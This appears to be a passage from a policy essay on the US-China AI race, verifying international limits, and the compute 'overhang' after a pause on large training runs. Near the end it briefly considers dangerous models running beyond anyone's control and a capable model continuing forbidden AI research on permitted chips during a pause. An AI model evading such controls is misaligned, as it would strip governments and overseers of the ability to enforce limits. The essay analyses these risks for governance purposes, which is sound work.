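The leading American companies are so close in capability that none of them could stop for long without falling behind. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI reports that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tie on its capability index.

China is much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of the country's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Chinese companies have made up for some of the shortfall by renting advanced chips abroad. Since 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule has required licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business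 Times reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

China may be closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic warned in May that Chinese companies could come within a few months of American ones by using computing power overseas and training on the outputs of American models.

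Chip controls could give the United States more time to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds about 1.3 months to the 12 months it needs to catch up. Halving the rate at which the leader's ideas spread adds 2.9 months, so better security at American companies might help more. But a country that expects to do worse in a race has less to gain from an agreement, because it would hold a smaller share of power afterwards. If the leader could expect 55% of control instead of half, the agreement in Gan's example would last about 11 months instead of 19.

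China may also want something different from the race. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use rather than aim for AGI. Chan (2026) describes a strategy that runs from chips to applications. If he is right, Beijing would give up less than Washington by agreeing to limit self-improvement, though it might reconsider if American AI began to move further ahead.

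The United States and China are talking, but they have put little in writing. After the May summit in Beijing, China announced a dialogue on AI, but the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement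 in the written statements released after the talks.

None of the reported terms limits AI research or lets inspectors into a data centre. It is also unclear who would negotiate such terms, since the Asia Society finds that neither government has a body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the United States to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. It also proposes building a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify. Both steps would be useful before the countries agree on any limit, because most verification methods aren't ready.

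### Overhang after a pause

Suppose countries ban large training runs for two years but allow everything else to continue. If the stock of chips keeps doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, it grows 16-fold. If algorithms keep becoming 3.5 times as efficient each year, their efficiency grows about 12-fold. The first large training run after the pause could then be about 200 times as powerful as the last one before it. AI might have advanced as far by that date without a pause, but through a series of models that people could have studied one at a time. Bostrom mentions a worse case, in which the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on ordinary consumer hardware and nobody could control them.

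The usual reply is that a broader limit leaves less to catch up on.

| What stops for two years | Growth in chips | Gain from algorithms | Possible jump at the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 16-fold | 12-fold | About 200-fold |
| Large training runs and algorithm research | 16-fold | None | 16-fold |
| Large training runs and growth in chips | None | 12-fold | 12-fold |
| All three | None | None | None |

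The table treats chips and algorithms as independent, though researchers need chips to test their ideas. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of AI's time horizon, which requires that slower growth in chips slow the discovery of algorithms too. If it does, stopping the growth in chips would leave a jump of less than 12-fold. But companies that can't buy more chips might search harder for efficient methods, some of which could work better at large scale once the limit ended.

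History provides little evidence about what happens when a limit ends. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped most battleship building, but aircraft kept improving, and the United States built a huge carrier fleet within a few years once it was at war. The war explains most of that buildup, so it is weak evidence that the treaty's limits led to a surge afterward.

A restart would probably fall short of the full 200-fold jump. Developers learn from each model how to train the next, and a team that had built nothing large for two years would make mistakes. Companies with no new models to sell might also buy fewer chips during the pause. The overhang is most worrying if a pause covers only training, investors keep paying for data centres because they expect it to end soon, and it then ends suddenly. Governments could instead raise the limit in steps. If they let the largest permitted training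 run double every three months, a 200-fold increase would take about 23 months. But they would have to enforce each step against companies that already owned enough chips to skip several.

A pause can reduce risk even if it creates an overhang. In Gan's simulations, a two-year pause by both countries cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7% while safety research continues, even though chips keep accumulating. This assumes that the first country to build the most advanced AI can end the danger from the other country's programme. If it can't, the risk is 79%, because the other country still completes its own dangerous takeoff. The scenario is invented, but the results suggest that what the less careful country does after the pause can matter more than the overhang.

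Bans on large training runs are relatively easy to check but leave the largest overhang. Limits on research would reduce the overhang, but they are very hard to check. Limiting chip production avoids much of this trade-off, since inspectors can watch the few factories that make chips. It would also prevent the growth in computing power that makes cheating quicker in Gan's model. But like the proposed halt to data-centre construction, it would hold back every use of AI.

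*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines controls on chips with limits on training and research. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines a similar plan and adds that once catastrophically dangerous AI exists, inspectors would also have to monitor the everyday use of models, even on small clusters. Otherwise a model capable of AI research might continue that research on permitted chips. Bostrom would pause at a late stage, when the system may itself be able to do the forbidden research, and this would make the pause much harder to enforce.
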